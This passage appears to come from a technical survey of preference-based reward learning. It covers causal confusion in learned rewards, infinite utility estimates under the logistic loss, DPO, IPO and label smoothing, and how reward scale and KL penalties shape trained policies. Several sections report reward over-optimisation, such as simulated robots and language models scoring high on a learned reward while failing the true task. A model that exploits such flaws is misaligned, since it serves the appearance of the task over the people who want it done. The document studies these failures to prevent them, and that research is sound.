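The usual way to check for a bad fit is to test the learned function on labelled pairs held out from training. This detects a function that has memorised its training pairs, but it misses a wrong weight on an untested feature if the held-out pairs come from the same source. If lists are only ever compared with lists and prose with prose, c drops out of the held-out comparisons too, and every value of c gets the same score. Similarly, a robot that had learned to prefer red boxes would score 100% on any number of new pairs of large red and small blue boxes.

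*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a language version of the box problem. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. If the four are always fruits in training, "pick the odd one out" and "pick whatever isn't a fruit" give the same answer every time. Reward models trained this way were often no better than chance (20%) on other categories, probably because they had learned the second rule.

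The clearest evidence comes from simulated robot tasks with a known true reward function, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took a well-trained policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs according to the true reward, trained a small neural network on the labels, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

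| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned / true reward | Learned reward of each policy | True reward of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward. The fourth column shows that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in all three tasks, so poor optimisation by reinforcement learning does not explain the bad policies.

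In most of the feeding robot's recorded trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth was almost as informative as the absolute distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speed happened to go with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast.

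Higher accuracy did not reliably indicate a better reward function. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward functions with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the states in the preference data but less closely on the states the trained policy visited.

Some of these failures have other explanations. The networks ordered about 95–99% of their training pairs correctly, so none had reached zero training error. In the scratching task, performance rose sharply once the network received an explicit signal for a successful scratch, which suggests that it had trouble learning this concept from the raw features. More data also helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. In a fifth task, making a simulated cheetah run, the reward function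 learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the good policy above the bad one. The true reward in that task depends mostly on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

### Language reward models with equal accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models trained on the same preferences can differ. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They also added a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in a pair towards a sum of zero, because each model could otherwise add its own constant to the rewards for each prompt, making scores from different models hard to compare.

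On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then used these models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With n = 2, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary 78% of the time. With n = 64, they agreed only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same pretraining run. Random picks would agree less than 2% of the time.

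About three-quarters of the apparent improvement from picking the best of 64 summaries held up when a different reward model did the scoring. A single summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that picked it and 2.35 under models from other pretraining runs. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

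This experiment matches the cone less closely than the robot study does, because its models get 29% of held-out pairs wrong and so are not error-free solutions. Models with equal accuracy may also have been right about different pairs, so some of the disagreement may have been there from the start. Still, the experiment shows that a team could pick any of the 25 models based on test accuracy and get noticeably different outputs depending on which one it chose.

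Training several reward models and distrusting any answer on which they disagree may help detect untested features, but agreement is weak evidence about a feature if the models all extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five models from different pretraining runs helped. As judged by a larger reward model, the selected summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, up from 85% with a single reward model. But the models also shared mistakes. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor lists. The models all favored them anyway, and after reinforcement learning against the averaged reward, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

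Reward models can also exaggerate a feature that the labels favor only slightly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same dataset. Some superficial features appeared more often on one side of the dataset's preference pairs. In controlled pairs that isolated each feature, the models often relied on it more than people did.

### What decides when the labels do not

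If the preference labels don't determine the weights in some direction, the learned weights depend on where training started. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They then used the reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The language models already differed in this way before any preference training.

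More data did narrow the gap, which partly revises the earlier account. With about 77,000 pairs, the two reward models moved closer together early in training and then stopped, still some way apart. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took about 100,000 to remove most of the difference. However, a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues caution that they followed only two dimensions of value, and that a reward model may need more data to lose its starting biases on many dimensions at once.

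### Testing on other prompts

A team can make held-out tests harder by using prompts and answers unlike those in training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. In most of its categories, the reward model has to pick one correct answer out of four. They report that scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, however, performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the reward model with the highest score may not be the best choice.

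*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning with small language models, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policy. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted policy quality better. This may be compatible with the best-of-n finding, since best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the language model already gives, while reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

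The source of the answers matters as well as the source of the prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared reward models' accuracy on answers from an existing dataset with their accuracy on answers from the policy about to be trained. Models that did well on the dataset's answers but badly on the policy's were poor at training policies, and tended to produce policies with high learned reward and low true reward. Even a test on the policy's own answers goes out of date as training changes those answers.

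A more direct remedy is to collect labels that test the missing directions. In the box example, one comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would show whether size outweighs color. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality. Rewriting an answer can change its style by accident, so the method also takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. If the reward model gives weight to bullet points regardless of the question, training on the tie penalizes that weight.

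Hwang and colleagues instead ask the person for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method splits the network's description of each trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, then trains the first part to account for the preference. In one version, the second part must give both trajectories the same score. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when correlations from the training data don't hold in the test data. Both methods require someone to know which features matter, and the original binary labels do not contain that information.

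## Why the logistic loss drives utility differences to infinity

A utility function can have zero training error even if it rates preferred options only 0.001 higher than the alternatives. The logistic loss avoids this weakness because it decreases as the utility difference grows. On many datasets, however, it keeps decreasing no matter how large the difference becomes, so no finite difference minimizes it.

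### Ten labels on one pair

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and let d = u(A) − u(B). The total loss is

L(d) = −7 log σ(d) − 3 log σ(−d)

Its slope is 10σ(d) − 7, which equals zero when σ(d) = 0.7. The best difference is therefore log(7/3), or about 0.85.

If A wins all ten comparisons, the slope becomes 10σ(d) − 10. Since σ(d) is below 1 for every finite d, the slope is always negative, and any increase in d lowers the loss. The total loss approaches zero as d grows but never reaches it. It is about 0.49 at d = 3, 0.067 at d = 5 and 0.0005 at d = 10.

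The estimate is also infinite if A wins its only comparison, even though one win out of one is much weaker evidence than ten out of ten. Adding a single loss makes the estimate finite. With 999 wins and one loss, the best-fitting utility difference is log 999, or about 6.9.

### Ford's condition

With more than two options, estimates can be infinite even if no option is undefeated. Suppose five professional and five amateur chess players have played many games. There were plenty of upsets within each group, but the professionals won every game against the amateurs. Adding 1 to every professional's utility leaves the differences within each group unchanged and raises every difference between the groups, so the loss falls. It falls again each time another 1 is added, so no finite utilities minimize it. A single amateur victory over a professional would make the estimated differences finite.

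The general rule is a 1957 result by Ford, which Fang and colleagues describe in their survey. The best utilities are finite, and unique up to an added constant, if for every division of the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. If two groups have been compared and one has won every comparison between them, no finite optimum exists. If nobody has compared the two groups, finite optima can still exist, but they are not unique, since each group can have its own added constant. An equivalent test is to draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser and check whether every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

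Fitted utilities usually stay finite for a leaderboard of chess players or language models, because each competitor has many results and some of them are upsets. In a dataset of language-model answers, some utilities usually diverge. An answer that appears in only one pair has either won or lost every comparison, so a utility fitted to that answer alone would go to plus or minus infinity.

### Separation in logistic regression

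Reward models don't give each answer a free-standing utility. They compute utilities from shared features, so Ford's condition does not apply directly. The matching result for logistic regression comes from a 1984 paper by Albert and Anderson, which *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits with showing that a finite estimate exists exactly when the data are not separated. For preference data with feature differences dᵢ, separation means that some weight vector w satisfies

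w · dᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair, and w · dᵢ > 0 for at least one

Moving the weights in the direction of such a w never lowers any utility difference and raises at least one, so the loss keeps falling as the weights move. If every option has a feature of its own and the comparison graph is connected, the data are separated exactly when they fail Ford's condition.

The four-option example is separated. The weights (3, 2) give a total loss of 0.33. Doubling them to (6, 4) lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying the original weights by ten, to (30, 20), lowers it to about 0.00005. All three sets of weights rank the options the same way.

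Contradictory labels do not always make the estimate finite, because the first inequality allows ties. Suppose a second rater prefers Q to P, so the labels for this pair are split one to one. No utility function can fit all three labels. But the weights (1, 2) tie P with Q and put R ahead of S by 3. Scaling up the weights keeps the tie and widens R's lead, to 30 if they are multiplied by ten, so the estimate for R and S is still infinite.

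### Why large models are usually in the separable case

If a model has at least as many features as there are training pairs, and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, then some weight vector gives every preferred option a lead of exactly 1. The data are then separable, even if the labels were chosen at random. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that data are always linearly separated when there are fewer observations than features. Separation can also be very likely with more observations than features if the features strongly predict the labels, because few labels then contradict the features' predictions.

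*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes logistic regression with random features when the numbers of features and observations grow in a fixed proportion. A finite estimate almost certainly exists if the signal strength is below a threshold, and almost certainly doesn't if it is above. The threshold depends on the proportion.

Language-model reward models often have billions of trainable parameters and are trained on perhaps a hundred thousand pairs, with one label each. No pair therefore has conflicting labels, and a network this flexible can in principle fit all of them. These theorems are about linear models, so they do not prove that such a network separates its data. A frozen network with a few thousand features in its last layer might well fail to. A short training run may also end far from a perfect fit, as it did for the small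 reward model in *OR Else*.

Where the data are separable, the engineer's training settings determine the scale of the utilities. Take a pair with one label and let gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a parameter a little way downhill on the loss, adjust the difference d from zero in small steps. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. Then d satisfies

e^d + d = t + 1

With the same single label throughout, the difference is about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these differences mean that A would beat B in about 90%, 99% and 99.9% of comparisons. Doubling the step size has roughly the same effect as training for twice as long.

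Teams often stop training early. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, cite an earlier finding that a reward model's loss on test data can start to rise after a single pass over the training data. They also explain why one pass can work well. Starting from equal rewards, one gradient step on the whole dataset gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. An option with only a few comparisons can't have many net wins, so it can't get a high reward.

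In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third option wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, fully minimizing the logistic loss gives it an infinite reward. A policy trained on this reward would always choose the third option, despite a thousand other labels showing that the first is good. A single gradient step instead scores the options by net wins, about 460 for the first and at most one for the third. These scores are still inaccurate, since they put the second option, at about −460, far below the third, which is equally good.

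### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, applies the logistic loss to the policy itself. Rearranging the formula for the best KL-regularised policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term cancels within a pair, so the utility difference between a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is λh, where

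h = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

measures how far training has shifted the odds of A over B, and the DPO loss is −log σ(λh). A large λ should keep the policy close to the reference policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this can fail completely. If A always beats B, the loss keeps falling however large λh gets. Since λ is fixed and positive, minimizing the loss sends h to infinity and the probability of B to zero, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. This can happen even when the true preference is not deterministic, because a few labels can all agree by chance. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, three labels will all favor A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous.

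Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small policy over three actions, a, b and c, on three labels: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every λ they tried. If an action loses at least once and never wins, DPO pushes its probability to zero. They expect this to be common in language data, where most answers appear rarely or only once.

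The result describes the optimum, but λ matters in a run that stops before reaching it. Suppose training stops when the utility difference is 2, so that h = 2/λ. With λ = 1, the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of e², or about 7. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or almost 500 million. λ may therefore work as expected in a short run but still be unreliable in a longer one.

Training a reward model first and then running reinforcement learning has the same flaw in principle, because the best-fitting reward is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Training stops while its rewards are still finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO fits the policy directly, so it lacks this accidental protection.

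### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the objective the policy maximises. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, KL-regularised reward maximisation is the same as maximising the average log odds of beating an answer drawn from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log odds have no upper limit. Raising the chance of a win from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log odds, while the same 0.9-point gain from 50% to 50.9% adds only 0.04.

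They propose maximising the chance of winning itself:

(average chance that an answer from π beats an answer from μ) − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where μ is the policy that produced the answers in the dataset. Let p(A) be the chance that A beats a random answer from μ. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(A) · exp(p(A)/λ), so for any two answers

h = (p(A) − p(B)) / λ

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so h is at most 1/λ. Increasing λ now always moves the policy closer to the reference.

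To learn this policy from labels, they fit h by least squares. If A and B are independent draws from μ, it is enough to aim for 1/λ when A wins and 0 when A loses, since the errors average out. Each label supplies two such data points, because "A beats B" is also "B loses to A". Reversing the pair changes the sign of h, so the two squared errors are

(h − 1/λ)² + (−h − 0)² = 2(h − 1/(2λ))² + a constant

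The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises (h − 1/(2λ))² for each label. The utility difference is λh, so its target is ½ whatever the value of λ.

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and A always beats B. IPO gives A a probability of σ(1/(2λ)), which is 51% for λ = 10, 62% for λ = 1 and 99.3% for λ = 0.1, while DPO gives A a probability of 100% for all three values of λ.

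Individual probabilities can still move far from the reference under IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not each probability separately. With λ = ½ and equal reference probabilities, A should be about 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 27% and 10% satisfy this, but so do 0.27% and 0.1%, with almost all the remaining probability on answers that no rater has seen. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique only if the dataset's answers cover everything the reference policy might produce, which is not feasible for a language model.

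One variant, Cal-DPO, deals with this more directly by adding two squared terms to a logistic loss, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes. One term pulls the preferred answer's log ratio to the reference towards a fixed positive number, and the other pulls the rejected answer's towards the negative of that number. These terms keep the optimum finite and stop both answers' probabilities from collapsing together, at least for answers in the dataset.

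### Label smoothing

An engineer can also keep the logistic loss and soften the labels. In label smoothing, a label of "A beats B" counts as 90% of a win for A and 10% of a win for B. The loss for the pair becomes

−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, so the best difference is log 9, or about 2.2. In general, a smoothing rate of ε caps the difference at log((1 − ε)/ε) for a pair with its own free utilities. A 1% rate raises the cap to about 4.6.

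Smoothing ensures that the loss has a finite minimizer over the whole dataset, because every loser gets a small share of a win. Each arrow in the comparison graph is matched by a lower-weight arrow in the opposite direction, so any connected graph satisfies Ford's condition. For a linear model, every difference vector appears with both signs, so no weight vector can separate the data.

Label smoothing is better seen as a deliberate pull towards indifference, with a strength the engineer chooses, than as a model of rater error. The usual justification for it is that raters sometimes press the wrong button, but modelling those slips gives different results. If a rater flips 10% of labels at random, the chance of seeing "A beats B" is 0.1 + 0.8σ(d), where d is the utility difference. When A wins every comparison, the likelihood under this model still rises however large d gets. When A wins 7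 of 10, the best d is log 3, or about 1.1. This is larger than the 0.85 from the plain logistic loss because slips account for some of B's wins. Label smoothing on the same ten labels gives a smaller difference, about 0.66.

### Iterative data smoothing

Label smoothing treats a pair with one label and a pair with a thousand unanimous labels alike, giving both a difference of 2.2. Zhu and colleagues wanted to trust the thousand labels more. In their method, each pass over the data updates the reward model and then moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

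new label = (1 − ρ) · old label + ρ · σ(predicted utility difference)

If the label is 1, the model predicts 0.6, and ρ = 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The method updates both the rewards and the labels, and the result for each pair depends on which changes faster. For a pair with many comparisons, the reward difference quickly reaches roughly the right value, while the labels are still close to the originals. For a pair with only one comparison, the reward difference barely moves at first, so the model keeps predicting about 50%. The label then moves towards 50% too, and the pair soon stops having any effect.

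The engineer still has to decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues model the process as a pair of differential equations and show in Theorem 3.3 that it has a single resting point, where the utility difference is zero and the label is one half. If each option wins some of the time, training for long enough therefore erases everything the model has learned about the pair. Their accuracy guarantee applies to the period after the rewards have settled but before the labels have moved much.

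The theorem does not seem to be right for a pair that one option always wins. Solving the equations for that case gives a resting point at

d = K / (1 + e^d), with K = αn/ρ

where α is the step size and n is the number of comparisons. For K = 0.1 the difference is about 0.05, for K = 10 it is 1.6, and for K = 1,000 it is 5.2. This is close to what Zhu and colleagues wanted, because more unanimous labels give a larger but still finite difference. But K depends on two settings that the engineer picks, so the data still don't determine the scale.

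Their main experiment used prompts and answers from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced the human labels with Bradley-Terry labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which served as the true reward. They then fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the ordinary logistic loss, the models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. When they used the reward models to train a small language model, the true reward eventually dropped under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one.

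Both methods used the version of the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the comparison was reasonably fair and early stopping alone does not explain the gain. But the labels, unlike human ones, followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and all the models are tiny by current standards. A separate simulation with 10 and 20 options used a single random seed.

### Does one target make all preferences equally strong?

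IPO sets the same target of ½ for every pair, even though a rater may strongly prefer one answer in one pair and barely prefer one in another. Repeated labels partly correct for this. If A wins all ten comparisons with B, the squared loss is lowest at a utility difference of 0.5. If A wins seven, the targets are +½ seven times and −½ three times, so the loss is lowest at their average, 0.2.

The table compares this with the other losses. The hinge loss is zero once the preferred option's utility is at least 1 higher than the other's. It comes from SLiC, a method that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares with DPO and IPO.

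| Loss for one label with difference d | Best difference, 10 wins of 10 | Best difference, 7 wins of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic: −log σ(d) | None (infinite) | 0.85 |
| Logistic with 10% label smoothing | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| Squared (IPO): (d − ½)² | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hinge (SLiC): max(0, 1 − d) | Any value from 1 up | 1 |

The objection applies much better to the hinge loss than to the squared loss. Under the hinge loss, the utility difference can be 1 in both columns, so a 70% majority can produce the same difference as a unanimous preference.

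Overlapping comparisons also produce unequal differences. With the three labels from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiment, the differences for a over b, b over c and a over c can't all be ½, because the first two must add up to the third. Least squares gives ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. With λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of a, b and c are then about 45%, 32% and 23%.

For isolated pairs with one label each, the objection is correct. In the four-option example, weights of (½, ½) meet the target of ½ exactly for both pairs. If the true weights are (3, 2), the true differences are 4 and 1, and S is better than Q, but the fitted weights make S and Q equal. Label smoothing also makes them equal, with weights of about (2.2, 2.2). In both cases, the tie comes from giving P's lead over Q and R's lead over S the same target, not from evidence that S and Q are equally good.

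Similar pairs can replace repeated labels if the model pools them. Suppose ten pairs each compare a short answer with a long one, and the short answer wins seven. A model whose only input is length must give the short answer the same lead in every pair, so it learns a lead of 0.2. A more flexible model can fit each pair separately, giving each winner a lead of ½, but then it doesn't learn how strong the preference for short answers is. Setting a different target for each pair would fix this, but it requires information that binary labels don't contain.

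### Evidence from trained language models

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four actions and left language models to future work. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that IPO and DPO generally reach a similar trade-off between KL divergence and performance. This fits the early-stopping explanation, since two losses with very different optima can behave alike if training stops before reaching either optimum.

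According to *ConfPO* (2025), many variants of DPO, including IPO, still show no consistent advantage over the original. The one exception it reports is SimPO, which did significantly better on two benchmarks of chat quality. SimPO keeps the logistic loss but subtracts a constant γ from the utility difference d, giving −log σ(d − γ). This increases the loss for small leads, but the loss still falls as d grows, without reaching a minimum, so the most successful variant in that comparison has no finite optimum. SimPO also divides each answer's log probability by its length and drops the reference policy, so the result does not show that γ helped.

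Under IPO, a wrong label on an isolated pair leads to a difference of −½ rather than minus infinity. But the squared loss also pulls harder the further a pair is from its target. If other labels put A ahead of B by 4, one wrong label pulls the difference down with a slope of 9 under the squared loss and just under 1 under the logistic loss. Some recent guides are more positive about IPO than these results warrant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes it as more robust to noisy labels and better at generalising because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. Zhao is more cautious and presents the finite target as one design choice among several.

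In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) change the penalty rather than the labels. They argue that KL divergence is too weak to prevent overfitting because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. If an answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, the ratio is 500 but its logarithm is only 6.2. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the penalty also grows with the ratio itself. They prove that the resulting policy can perform nearly as well as any policy that the dataset covers well, even if the dataset covers other policies badly. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards in a bounded range, which rules out an answer that would win every time, however often raters repeated the comparison.

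## How the size of utility differences affects the trained policy

Depending on the training settings, a reward model's scores for two answers may differ by 0.002 or by 20. Some ways of using the scores depend only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. The weights (3, 2) and (0.003, 0.002) rank the four medical answers identically, so best-of-n makes the same choice with either. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, however small its utility differences are.

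Finding the best answer can also take less data than accurately learning the reward differences between answers. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies a policy that always picks the answer its reward model ranks first. The number of comparisons needed to keep the expected loss of true reward below ε grows only as log(1/ε), while existing guarantees for recovering a whole KL-regularised policy need a number proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes that every reward function in the model class scores its best answer above the rest by at least a fixed amount. This assumption excludes near-ties for first place, which binary labels alone do not rule out.

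### Reward scale and the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the sizes matter. For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. For each unit moved, the expected reward rises by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises by

λ [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

At the optimum no such move helps, so the two amounts are equal. Rearranging gives

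π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, written as odds. The reward and λ appear only as a ratio, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing λ by c.

If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and λ is 0.1, the result depends on the utility difference as follows.

| Utility difference | Factor by which the odds grow | Probability of the better answer |
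|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

A reward model with a difference of 0.002 ranks the answers correctly, but training on it barely changes the policy. Lowering λ to 0.0002 would raise the probability of the higher-scoring answer to 99.995%. Zhao notes that as λ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy can produce, regardless of how much higher they score.

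A value of λ therefore means little without the scale of the reward. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tests λ at 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual values, because its reward has a large magnitude. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a common alternative to choosing λ directly, which is to adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. With this method, doubling all the rewards roughly doubles λ, and the trained policy stays about the same.

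The equivalence holds at the optimum, but real training runs often stop before reaching it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed the reward during training and measured how a small language model's behavior responded at different values of λ. The initial response did not depend on λ. The response later levelled off at about half of what the 1/λ rule predicts, as if training had an extra penalty.

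At the optimum, training k times in a row, with each new run using the previous run's policy as its reference, should have the same effect as training once with λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that in practice the learned reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher when the reference was reset than when λ was lowered.

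### Why nearly equal rewards slow learning

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Take two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by d, and let θ be the log odds of the better one. At the start, the expected reward rises by d/4 per unit of θ. This slope is 0.25 when d = 1 and 0.0005 when d = 0.002, so with the same step size, learning starts 500 times more slowly in the second case.

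Razin and colleagues generalise this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the current policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared utility difference between two independently sampled answers. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, the variance is close to zero, even if the model ranks those answers perfectly.

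Their Theorem 1 assumes rewards between −1 and 1, a language model that chooses each token through a softmax (the standard function for turning scores into probabilities), exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is then at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Dividing every utility difference by 1,000 divides the variance by a million and, other things being equal, makes this minimum time 100 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, because the policy hardly changes. The constant of proportionality depends on λ, on the maximum answer length, and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. In principle, a network that became much more sensitive during training could avoid the slowdown.

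Theorem 2 compares reward models directly, for a simplified policy in which every answer has its own adjustable score. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward by a given amount, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one does so quickly, provided λ is small enough. The accurate model's rewards all lie in a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives a reward of 1 to a single good answer and orders nearly all the others wrongly, which does little harm because the policy soon gives the good answer most of the probability. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate models are usually bad for training.

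In experiments on more ordinary cases, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on labels from this true reward, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. All the rewards were on a common overall scale.

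| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on the learned models, the true reward could level off or fall.

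After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. But the comparison covers only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. In three variants of the experiment, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance predicted the gain in the learned reward better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all four versions, as expected from a theory about the speed of training.

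The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely answers well and another's badly. Among four public reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain for a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but the smallest for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

### When the large differences are wrong

High variance helps only if the reward model scores better answers higher. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four reward models and produced the largest gain in learned reward, 0.583, but the smallest gain in true reward, 0.094. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had slightly lower variance and was much more accurate. It raised the learned reward by 0.288 and the true reward by 0.167.

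More training on a flawed reward can make the policy worse. In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with three answers. The first two each have a probability of 49% under the reference policy, and the third has 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score that favors the third answer. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the KL formula gives these results:

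| λ | Probability of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

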